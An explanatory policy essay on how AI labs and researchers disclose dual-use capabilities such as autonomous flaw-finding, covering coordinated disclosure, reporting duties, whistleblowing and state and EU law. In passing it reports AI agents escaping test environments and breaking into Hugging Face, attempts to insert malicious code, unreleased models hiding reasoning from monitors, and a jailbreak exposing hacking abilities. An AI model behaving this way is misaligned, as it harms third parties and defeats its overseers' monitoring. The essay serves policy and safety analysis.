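# Disclosing dual-use AI capabilities: the duties of researchers and labs, and how one lab's release affects the others

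## What can be disclosed, to whom, and when

A dual-use AI capability is something an AI system can do that materially helps both protective and harmful aims. Finding flaws in software is the standard example, because someone who knows where a program is weak can repair it or break into it. The people who discover such a capability, usually staff at the company that trained the system, have to decide whom to tell and whether anyone else may use it. Disclosure means telling someone outside the team that a capability exists, how strong it is or how the team obtained it. Release means letting people outside the company use a model, through a service or as a file.

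Suppose a lab's testers give an unreleased model the source code of a popular web browser and ask it to look for weaknesses. Within days the model finds dozens and, without further help, writes programs that use several of them to take control of a test computer. Real labs have come close to this. While staff at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, were checking a flaw in the Firefox browser and reporting it to Mozilla, the browser's maker, Claude found fifty more inputs that crashed the program. In April 2026 the company claimed that another model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and then limited public access to it (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026, *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*).

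The lab in the example is a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Frontier labs usually publish a system card with a major model, which describes the lab's tests, what the model could do and the safeguards in place. Safeguards are measures that make misuse harder, such as refusals, monitoring, account checks and protection against theft. A lab safety policy underlies the system card and sets out in advance which safeguards a model will need once it reaches a given level of ability. At an international summit in May 2024, leading labs pledged to write such policies, according to *Double-edged tech*, a brief from the European think tank CFG.

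### Which capabilities count as dual-use

Other definitions exist, and the choice among them affects what a lab has to report. CFG takes its definition from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement that 42 countries recognise, under which an item is dual-use if it serves both civilian and military purposes. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, used "dual-use" for models that pose a serious risk to security or public health, for instance by automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws. The passage listing those risks mentions no benefits. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, borrowed the order's wording because they found no standard definition, and many of the 66 experts they interviewed complained that the existing ones were too vague. A lab that cannot tell what counts as dual-use may flood the authorities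 with reports to avoid liability, or may keep quiet for fear that a report falls outside legal protection.

Flaw finding passes the test easily. O'Brien and colleagues treat finding unknown flaws for an attack and finding them for repair as the same ability, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that defenders can use it to find and patch weaknesses before attackers do. Defenders also want working demonstrations of exploits, although exploitation, the other half of what the testers saw, looks more one-sided. Project Zero (2019), Google's team for finding unknown flaws, has published demonstration code, arguing that it helps network administrators decide which patches to install first and lets security experts check their defences.

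General scientific reasoning is much harder to classify. It helps both vaccine researchers and poisoners, but so does arithmetic, and a definition broad enough to include arithmetic wouldn't help anyone decide what to report. The definition therefore depends mostly on how "materially" is interpreted. *The LLM Mirage* (2026), which proposes a definition of AI weaponisation, considers only what a system can do now or after marginal changes. This would exclude a crop-monitoring model that needs substantial retraining before it can identify military targets, but include a model that can already design a workable synthesis route for a nerve agent. On that approach, the lab would report the specific tasks its testers saw the model complete instead of listing "reasoning". It would still have to search for dangerous skills, because they can be by-products of training for something else. For example,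 labs train models to write code for commercial reasons, and *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that coding skill carries over directly to finding and exploiting software flaws.

Some abilities fail the test, such as a model's ability to hide what it is doing from the people who supervise it. The executive order listed this ability as a danger, and it is hard to name anyone it protects. Supervisors who know about the ability can watch for it, which is a reason to disclose it but not to let anyone use it. An ability also doesn't pass the test just because it has a protective counterpart. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) pairs an attacker's skill at staying hidden with a defender's skill at detecting intruders, but a model could have either skill without the other. Happe and colleagues conclude that a maker should keep a tool from the public if it lowers the barrier to misuse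 significantly more than it aids defence.

### Five things to share and four audiences

The lab with the flaw-finding model could say only that the capability exists. It could also share its test results (how many flaws the model found, of what kinds and at what cost) or explain the training method that produced the skill. These are all forms of disclosure. Release means letting other people use the model or giving away its weights, the numbers set by training that let anyone with enough computing power run a copy.

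Each possible audience can use this information differently. Government agencies can test the model themselves and warn the operators of power grids or hospitals. Vetted defenders, in this case the browser's maker and other software maintainers and security firms whose identity the lab has checked, can fix flaws in the software. Rival labs can test their own models for the same skill. The public is everyone else, including attackers.

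| What the lab shares | Government | Vetted defenders | Rival labs | The public | Can the lab undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of the capability | Confidential notice | Early warning | Prompt to test their own models | Announcement | No |
| Test results | Full report | Flaws in their own software | Results and test design | Summary in a system card | No |
| Training method | Briefing under secrecy | Seldom needed for repairs | Shortcut to the same capability | Recipe for anyone with the computing power | No |
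| Use of the model | Access for testing | Restricted access to scan their own code | Access to compare safeguards | General service | Future use only |
| Weights | Copy on a secure machine | Copy on their own systems | Copy they can build on | Open-weight release | Only if the holder deletes every copy; never after an open release |

Account access is the easiest kind of disclosure to reverse, because the lab can close an account at any time, but it can't take back exploits the user has already saved. A government agency might return or delete a copy of the weights, though the lab would have to trust that the agency had kept no other copy. The lab cannot recall an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. It also loses most of its safeguards, because anyone with the weights can run the model without the lab's monitoring and account checks, and can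 retrain it to stop refusing requests.

Announcing that the capability exists, even without giving details, can be an information hazard, a risk of harm from spreading true information. Until the first lab announces a model that finds and exploits flaws unaided, rivals and attackers cannot be sure that anyone can build one. Project Zero takes roughly the view that announcing a single flaw is harmless, because all complex software contains flaws and an attacker learns little from hearing that somebody has reported one in a particular product. That reasoning applies poorly to a new capability. According to O'Brien and colleagues, defenders have time to prepare only if hostile actors either do not know of the capability or know of it but have no access to a system that has it. An announcement removes the first condition, though it reveals much less once several labs have comparable models.

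### How security researchers disclose a flaw

The vocabulary of this debate comes largely from computer security, where researchers have long had to decide what to do about flaws in other people's products. According to Happe and colleagues, supporters of full disclosure publish openly to force defenders to act, while vendors and emergency response teams prefer that researchers report the flaw privately, allow time for a patch and then publish. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the organised form of private reporting. CERT, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, says the purpose of coordinated disclosure is to reduce the adversary's advantage while someone mitigates the flaw.

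When a lab finds a flaw in a browser, it sends the browser's maker a private technical report and sets a deadline, commonly 90 days. The maker confirms the flaw, writes a patch and ships it to users. The lab then publishes the details, often after waiting to give users time to install the patch. If the deadline passes with no patch, the lab publishes anyway.

That last step exists because letting vendors choose the disclosure date worked poorly. Project Zero recounts that its researchers did this for more than a decade, and that many fixes took over six months while some never came. Under the team's 90-day deadline, vendors had fixed 95.5% of 2,131 reported flaws in time as of July 2025. The figure probably overstates how well deadlines work in general, since the team acknowledges that some vendors put its reports ahead of reports without a deadline. The team also argues that fixes are urgent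 even when a flaw is kept secret, because attackers regularly find the same flaws on their own.

Capable models have made that happen more often, and finders are shortening their deadlines in response. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced in November that Project Zero would publish every flaw 90 days after reporting it, shortening the deadline to 60 days from February 2027 and 30 days from January 2028. She also dropped the extra 30 days that the team used to allow for a patch to spread, because attackers with language models can now work out a flaw from its patch almost at once. Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) set deadlines of 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others, starting in January 2027. Unlike Project Zero, Anthropic will still wait 30 days after a patch before it publishes full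 technical details.

Maintainers may not be able to keep up. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure*, expects that many will "burn out and give up". Vendors told Silvanovich that an immediate cut would expose unfixed flaws to attackers, so Project Zero is making the change in steps. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source projects by 2 November 2026 and knew of patches for 629, about one in eight. The real backlog is somewhat smaller than these figures imply, because more than 3,000 of the reports were sent without an independent check and may include false alarms, and because patches lag behind reports. Even so, finding flaws has become faster than fixing them.

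### Where a capability differs from a flaw

The lab's testers have found weaknesses in the browser and learned that the model can find such weaknesses. The procedure above fits the weaknesses, which are ordinary flaws, but it only partly fits the model's capability.

A capability has no single vendor who can patch it. Mozilla can repair a flaw in Firefox, but a model that finds flaws on request is working as intended. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a policy on safety or other undesirable effects, so skill at finding bugs is not necessarily a flaw. The lab can put safeguards around its own model, but the weaknesses that need repair are in other people's software. O'Brien and colleagues therefore propose a clearing house, ideally inside government, that would take reports from finders and pass the serious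 ones to whichever defenders can act. For a cyber capability, those might be the operators of critical infrastructure; for a biological one, they might be the companies that synthesise DNA and could screen their orders. With so many parties involved, nobody can say when the problem is fixed, so a disclosure deadline has no obvious end point.

An outsider who discovered the capability in a released model would first have to work out where to send a report. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no disclosure channel.

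The second difference is that the ability to find flaws recurs in every model of comparable strength, and those models cost less to train each year. By contrast, a patch removes a browser's flaw for every user who installs it, and other browser makers don't have to do anything. The nearest parallel in AI to a recurring capability is what Longpre and colleagues call a universal flaw, which can affect many AI systems at once. Anyone who finds one has to notify each developer separately, because recipients do not pass reports on by default. Anthropic argued in *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* that developers need a process for disclosing significant risks, and the remedies for them, to each other. Conventional disclosure has a precedent in Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in several manufacturers' processors, for which Project Zero extended its 90-day deadline to 216 days.

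Recurrence also changes who sets the deadline. The finder of a flaw picks a date and the vendor works towards it. When a lab discovers a capability, defenders have until another developer builds an equally strong model or a thief copies the lab's own, and the lab controls only the risk of theft.

### Owing disclosure and silence at once

A lab can have a duty to disclose and a duty to withhold at the same time, because the two can concern different audiences. When its testers finish, the lab with the flaw-finding model has reason to tell a government agency that the capability exists and how strong it is, and to tell the browser's maker about each flaw. It has equally good reason to keep the exploits and the training method from the public. The duties also change over time, and once the patch is out, the lab may have a duty to publish details that it should withhold in the first week.

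Information given to one audience is hard to keep from others, though. By default, Project Zero refuses to share its reports with other organisations affected by a flaw, even well-meaning ones, because it has seen such sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and arbitrary choices about whom to include. A lab that briefs two hundred vetted defenders runs the same risks with more valuable information.

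The duties conflict when the same audience includes people who need the information and people who would abuse it, as the public always does. Cryptography can partly resolve this conflict for individual flaws. Anthropic publishes a ledger of hashes, short fingerprints computed from the text of each finding. The project's name and the type of flaw appear only when the disclosure window closes. Readers cannot recover a finding from its hash, but once the details are published, they can check them against the hash to verify what the lab knew and when. The ledger does not help a volunteer who maintains a vulnerable program, is not on the lab's list of approved defenders, and needs to know this month that attackers may soon have a similar model.

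## When there is a duty to report a dangerous capability

The lab ought to report what it has found to that volunteer, or to anyone else outside the lab, if four conditions hold: the lab knows of a serious danger, other people could reduce the danger if the lab told them about it, they would not learn of it in time by other means, and telling them has small drawbacks compared with the harm it could prevent.

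Ordinary morality includes a similar duty to warn. A hiker who finds a bridge washed out and meets a family walking towards it ought to tell them, even though he did nothing to the bridge. The lab has a stronger duty than the hiker because it built the model and hopes to make money from it. But it did not create the flaws in the browser, and if a rival will soon have a model that finds them, some of the danger exists whatever the first lab does. The lab has a duty to warn others about that part of the danger, as the hiker does, simply because it knows and they don't.

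### Uncertain findings and false alarms

Labs often cannot say how dangerous a model is. Several experts told O'Brien and colleagues that existing tests might miss the risks that worried the experts, and that a test built for one company's model does not transfer easily to another's. Some tests have since become too easy to be informative. In August 2026 Anthropic said it was less confident in its latest assessment than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

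False alarms take time from people who could be fixing something else, and too many can cause real warnings to be missed. O'Brien and colleagues point to the CyberTipline, the US hotline for online child sexual abuse material, which has had trouble managing the reports it receives. Labs may also exaggerate the danger, since announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell advertises how good it is. Reason's *AI Companies Learn the Word No* (2026) found plenty of self-interest in Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview, because the restriction made the company look responsible and slowed rivals who might copy the model.

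The duty to report does not require certainty, because a specialist office can repeat the test and drop the finding if it doesn't hold up. *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024), a memo asking the US Congress to set up such an office, estimated that 15 staff and $8 million a year would cover between 100 and 1,000 reports. That is $8,000 to $80,000 per report, far less than a successful attack on a power grid would cost. A lab can therefore report to the office on fairly weak evidence, but it needs much stronger evidence before it warns the public, because nobody would check the claim before people acted on it.

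### What the recipients can do

A warning does no good if the recipient cannot act on it. According to O'Brien and colleagues, a government that learns of a new capability can order tests of other models trained on a similar scale to see how widespread the capability is, and cloud companies can refuse to run a dangerous model. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, say any government recipient should be able to protect and understand the information, have the staff and legal authority to respond, and be independent enough to respond impartially. They concede that governments will need time to build these abilities. Where no agency has them, a lab has less reason to report to the government and more reason to report directly to the people who can write a patch.

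Officials who receive a report that a model can break into a popular browser may also want to use that capability for attack. The US government already uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell a vendor about a software flaw or keep the flaw for its own operations, and Kraprayoon and colleagues count this process among the existing parts of a warning system. The public also cannot assume that labs will object. According to Reason, Anthropic said during its dispute with the Pentagon that it had only two exceptions to military use of its models, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, so offensive hacking was not among them.

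Kolt and colleagues suggest that a developer could tell some agencies about a dangerous capability and not others. That helps only as long as the chosen agency doesn't share the information, and the 2024 proposal expects it to. In a biological example, O'Brien and colleagues name the Defense Department as a possible leader of the response. The lab can protect itself better by reporting the individual flaws to the browser's maker the same day it tells the government about the capability. Once users have installed the patches, those flaws are of little use to a spy agency, although the agency may still ask for the model.

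### Timing and cost

The third premise is strongest before release, when only the lab and the testers it invites can know what the model does. Once the model is on sale, outside researchers can test it themselves, and the lab's report adds mostly detail. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Logan Graham of Anthropic estimated that other companies would release models with capabilities like those of Mythos Preview in six to 18 months, and gave this as a reason to speak publicly. If he was right, security teams that heard the warning in April had at least six months to prepare before a rival's release.

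Labs have most reason to dispute the fourth premise, that reporting does them little harm. Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, warn that reporting may reveal trade secrets to competitors, damage the company's reputation and expose it to lawsuits. A lab that must disclose whatever its tests find may also test less thoroughly. Kolt and colleagues propose legal protection for companies that report, and reports to other developers that leave out the company's name. Developers might also pay a deposit in advance and get it back in instalments as they report in good faith. The deposit addresses a lab's fear that it will report while its rivals keep quiet, but the legal protection probably matters more because it removes a reason not to look for danger.

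The burden of reporting depends on what the report must include. Kolt and colleagues propose that labs give governments the design of their models, their training data and their training techniques. O'Brien and colleagues would leave all of this out, because it is commercially sensitive and thieves could use it to build a competing system. For a duty to warn, the shorter report is better, because defenders seldom need the training method. A regulator may have good reason to ask for more if it wants to judge whether a lab trains its models safely, but that is separate from the duty to warn.

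The government's response to a report can harm a lab more than a leaked secret would. In June 2026 Amazon told US officials about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's refusals, that could expose the hacking capabilities of Anthropic's Fable 5. Officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take Fable and Mythos down, and the export controls that followed led the company to take both offline entirely, according to unnamed sources in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). Labs that saw this may hesitate to report on themselves. An agreed severity scale and a fixed time for the company to reply would have made the government's response easier to predict, and would give labs less to fear from reporting.

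### From finder to defender

The 2024 proposal by O'Brien and colleagues would supply such rules. Its clearing house, called the coordinator, would take reports from finders, including a lab's own staff, the evaluators the lab hires, independent researchers and government testers. It would alert defenders, including government agencies, other labs and security companies.

If Congress had built the whole system, the lab whose flaw-finding model had just taken control of the test computer would fill in a standard form. It would give the model's name, every dual-use test and its result, the amount of computing power used in training, and the current and planned safeguards. The lab's electronic signature would move the report ahead of those from unknown senders. The proposal sets no deadline for this step, but it cites a US law that gives operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report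 a serious cyber incident.

The coordinator's staff now decide what kind of danger this is and how urgent it is. O'Brien and colleagues want a scale like the one the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses for software flaws. CISA's scale leads to one of four decisions, from "Track" to "Act", based on factors such as the effect on the public and how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw. Everyone using the scale has to mean the same thing by it. Otherwise, one official might call a danger "high" at ten expected deaths and another only at a thousand. The browser finding might cause no deaths directly, but it affects a great many people and the model needs no human help, so the staff choose "Act".

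They send the report to a CISA-led working group on cyber threats, which includes other agencies, companies and outside experts. CISA's staff repeat the test, find the result alarming and alert the National Security Council, which coordinates the government's response to the gravest threats. Meanwhile, the lab strengthens its protection against theft. Over the following months, it works with the agencies to search the software of power grids and other essential services for flaws, and the operators fix the flaws found. In a similar scenario by O'Brien and colleagues, a hostile state builds a comparable model a year later, attacks American infrastructure and achieves very little.

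That ending depends on operators patching quickly. Judging by the backlog of flaws that Anthropic has reported to open-source projects, many would probably still be exposed. A year's lead may also be optimistic, as Graham's estimate started at six months. The early warning would not prevent all the damage, but it would let operators start with the systems whose failure would do the most harm.

The beginning and end of this chain exist today. Labs and governments test models. The UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, including attempts to insert malicious code into an open-source project, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Labs also report flaws directly to software makers. In between, the US had only a makeshift coordinator in 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security,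 which administers export controls. The bureau received compulsory reports on capabilities under the 2023 executive order, but Kraprayoon and colleagues found that it had neither the mandate nor the resources to coordinate a response and passed little on to other agencies. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ending that reporting requirement, though newer laws require some large developers to report certain risks.

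Kraprayoon and colleagues had warned that the order might not last. As a fallback, they suggested contracts under which labs would report voluntarily and agencies would promise to keep the reports confidential and not use them in antitrust cases. Their first choice of coordinator was the Bureau, which already had the reports and staff who understood AI hardware, but a research organisation such as MITRE could coordinate if no agency did. O'Brien and colleagues left the choice open and noted that companies might speak more freely to the US AI Safety Institute, because it belonged to an agency with no regulatory powers. Such a body would probably hear more from cooperative labs, but it could do little about a lab that did not report.

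Two gaps would remain even with a coordinator. Existing agencies cover hacking and disease, but in 2024 no agency had clear responsibility for a model that deceives its supervisors or acts on its own. The coordinator would have to handle such a report itself until someone else took over. The proposal also covers only US companies, US law and the US government, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. A browser has users around the world, but other governments would hear of the danger only if the US government chose to tell them.

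### Models that never leave the lab

The lab has a duty to report the flaw-finding model even if it never releases it, because none of the four premises mentions release. Even if no customer can misuse the model, a thief could copy it, an employee could abuse it, and a rival could train an equal. The lab will also probably use the model itself, and models have caused harm during internal work. Axios reported that during testing, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. It also reported that Anthropic and Meta had described similar escapes from their own test environments.

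The question reached the news in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources who said that the gap between AI's power and human control over it was widening dangerously fast. According to the summary in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, some unreleased models had hidden how they reached their answers or given explanations meant to satisfy the people monitoring them. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* describes a debate over whether to keep future models for internal use only, and reports that some insiders wanted to stop training new ones while others were confident that the companies could fix the problem.

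These claims come from unnamed sources, so readers cannot tell how senior the sources are, how many saw the tests themselves, or how many of their colleagues disagree. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* quotes Jensen Huang as calling such fears a distraction, although he also said the labs should shut down if their models proved unsafe. Huang has a commercial interest in continued training because his company, Nvidia, sells the chips that labs train on. OpenAI has acknowledged part of the story, that two of its models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The sources' broader claim, that control is slipping in general, remains unconfirmed.

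OpenAI responded to the worries by saying it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage, IBTimes UK reported. It had also delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen its security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. If a company accepts that internal models can be unsafe, it can't consistently argue that its duty to report begins at release.

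Anthropic already discloses some information about models it has not released. Anthropic (2023) first published its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The version that took effect in February 2026 requires Risk Reports, public documents that quantify the risk across all the company's deployed models. It also provides for updates on individual models between regular reports. In April the company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees it, the power to request outside review of the Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Some of the policy's commitments depend on what competitors do.

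The August 2026 report described "Model 2", an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos 5 and that Anthropic had no plans to release. According to Axios, staff used both models heavily for coding and for generating data. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment (a model pursuing aims its makers did not intend) in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". Outsiders could not have discovered any of this on their own. The report therefore meets part of the duty, because governments and rivals learn from it that such a model exists and that its maker is less sure of its limits.

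A Risk Report is less useful to a particular defender because anyone can read it, so Anthropic cannot safely include the details that would help the maker of a vulnerable program. The company also judges its own conduct. In the same 186-page document, it concluded that it need not pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described there, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Outside reviewers can test that reasoning, but the people who have to make repairs still need a confidential warning.

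However, a duty to report every internal model would be unworkable. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains many exploratory versions that it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. Reporting each version would produce the excess of reports that the coordinator is supposed to avoid. It makes more sense to require a report when testers find a substantially new dangerous capability, or when staff begin to rely on a model that has one. The lab in the example would then report its flaw-finding model in the week of the test, and again only if a later version became much stronger.

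### When the employer stays silent

A researcher who believes the lab is hiding such a finding should usually raise it inside the company first, because managers may already have told an agency in confidence or may know of a mistake in the test. Anthropic, for example, has a policy against retaliation and a channel for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and in early 2026 it added a way to ask informally about possible breaches. The channel is less useful to someone who thinks the company is following a policy that is too weak, because they have no breach to report.

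If the company still does nothing, the four premises apply to the researcher, who knows less than the company and has more to lose. Someone who ran one alarming test may not have seen the safeguards that other teams have built, and speaking out may end the researcher's career. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2024 that staff at AI companies had no whistleblower protection and that many had signed non-disclosure agreements, although some legislatures have since added protection. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reported that twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives had pressed OpenAI over safety researchers it had fired and asked its chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argued that the firings showed the danger of leaving companies to regulate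 themselves. Koch helps AI whistleblowers speak out, so he is not neutral, but other staff may draw the same conclusion from the firings, whatever OpenAI's reasons were.

Such burdens can make reporting optional when it would otherwise be a duty. Few people would blame an employee who kept a job instead of reporting a doubtful test result to an agency that might ignore it. Silence is harder to excuse when the evidence is strong, many people could die and nobody else is going to speak. Going outside the company is justified when the danger is serious, another expert could check the evidence, and reporting internally has failed or clearly would fail. The researcher should also choose a recipient who can act, and disclose only what the recipient needs in order to act.

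By that standard, a government agency is usually a better first choice than a journalist. O'Brien and colleagues recommend a whistleblowing channel staffed by people who understand AI risk, since existing government hotlines may not have anyone able to recognise a serious finding. Going to the press makes more sense when the complaint is that the company has misled the public or that the agency has ignored a report, because publicity can change both. The sources who spoke to Mills described their fears in general terms and stayed anonymous, which protects them and gives attackers little useful information but leaves outsiders with little to verify. Jacob Coxon, by contrast, spoke under his own name. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported in September that he was leaving his job as a researcher at Anthropic.

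A researcher at the lab with the flaw-finding model, like the lab itself, might have to warn both the browser's maker and the agency, and should do so in separate reports. The researcher need not tell the maker that a model found the flaws or give the agency the exploits.

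## What laws and governments require

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI. These laws require labs to publish safety policies, summarise their risk assessments and report certain incidents, but none would require the lab to send either report when its testers first see the model take control of a computer. The European Union comes closer to requiring labs to disclose capabilities. The US federal government required this from October 2023 to January 2025 and has since relied mostly on requests.

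A regulator or court can penalise a lab that breaks a statute or an export order. A lab may refuse a government request, though it might expect worse treatment afterwards. Breaking a voluntary promise usually does only some damage to a lab's reputation, unless a law makes the promise binding.

### The state laws and the EU rules

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use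 the same two thresholds. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July.

The EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Act has no revenue test. A Code of Practice from July 2025 sets out one way to meet the Act's duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act.

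| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety policy and audit from 1 January 2028 | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds | Same thresholds | Providers of models above 10²⁵ operations on the EU market |
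| What the public gets | Safety policy; a report with each new model, with risk assessments if the developer is large | Same | Same, plus a yearly audit report | Under the Code, summaries of the safety policy and model report where these help reduce risk |
| What the government gets | Summaries of internal-use risk assessments, normally quarterly, to the Office of Emergency Services | Same, to an office in the Department of Financial Services; ownership details every two years | Same, to the state's emergency management agency; ownership details every year | Notice to the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold; under the Code, the safety policy and model report |
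| Deadline for incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other legal duties | Same | Same, but the auditor sees the full text | In public summaries, commercial secrets and details that would weaken safeguards |
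| Does internal use count? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Uncertain if the model never reaches the market |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Whistleblowers | Special protection for staff who handle catastrophic risk | No section in the act | Special protection for the same group | General EU whistleblower directive |

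The redaction rules let a lab leave exploits and its training method out of its published report. The lab must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. However, the lab itself decides what it must remove to protect public safety. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require an auditor with no financial interest in the company to read the unredacted documents each year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires such an audit.

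The American fines are small. California's maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to it, and a much smaller share for the leading labs. The EU's maximum would be at least fifteen times as large for the same company, and it rises with revenue. California also requires smaller frontier developers to report incidents, but its penalty clause mentions only large ones.

The state laws make the voluntary promises in a large developer's published safety policy binding, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer breaks them. The developer can still change the policy if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The legislature also let developers set their own capability thresholds. If a developer's policy relaxes a requirement when a rival moves ahead, that exception also applies under the law.

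### Why a dangerous finding is not an incident

Suppose the lab with the flaw-finding model is a large developer in California. The test result by itself doesn't start the 15-day clock, because the law requires a report only of a "critical safety incident". There are four kinds:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to the model's weights, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
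- the developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- the model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The first kind leaves out thefts that have not yet led to an attack, even though a warning would help defenders most at that point. If a thief copies the flaw-finding model on Monday and attacks nobody until Friday, the lab has no incident to report under this law on Tuesday. The EU's Code of Practice is better here because it asks signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days.

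The escape of OpenAI's agents during testing is harder to classify. The agents broke into Hugging Face, but nobody has reported a death or injury. California's duty would therefore probably depend on whether the agents deceived OpenAI to evade its controls in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If they only got through a weak barrier, the break-in was arguably not a critical safety incident, even though it affected another company.

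The lab would have to disclose something about the capability in other ways. If it assesses the risk of using the model internally, it must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months. California lets the lab set another reasonable schedule, but New York's office must agree to any change. The summary could arrive weeks after the test and need not include the raw results.

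The lab must also publish a report when it deploys the model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving the model to outside evaluators doesn't count, but giving it to the browser's maker to search for flaws probably does. So a lab that first gives the model to a few vetted defenders may have to tell the public that same day that the model exists. The lab can redact the report but can't delay it until the patches are out.

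A large developer's published report must summarise the assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. The report therefore has to reveal a capability only if that capability could lead to a catastrophe, which the law defines as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon counts even when a human directs every step, but a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A model that coaches a hacker through a break-in could therefore fall outside the definition. The lab's model wrote its exploits without help, so it might fall within the definition, depending on how much damage it could do.

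The definition also excludes information that a model gives out if the public can already get it in much the same form elsewhere. California and its two followers limit this exception to sources "other than a foundation model", so a lab can cite a textbook but not a rival's chatbot that gives the same answer.

California's lawmakers seem to have wanted more than incident reports, since one reason they gave for the reporting duty was that it would help the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge". In practice the duty usually begins after harm has occurred. Incidents are easier to legislate for because they have a date and a victim, while a duty to report every worrying capability would bring back the vague definitions and excessive reports that experts described to O'Brien and colleagues. But the legislature could have required a report whenever a model crosses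 a threshold in the lab's own policy. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) calls SB 53 a foundational but limited regime and asks whether rules centred on disclosure adequately address catastrophic risk.

The state laws also require little of officials once they receive an incident report. California's officials may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but they have no duty to warn a browser's maker or the operator of a power grid. The public gets an anonymised yearly summary, from January 2027 in California, a year later in New York and two years later in Illinois.

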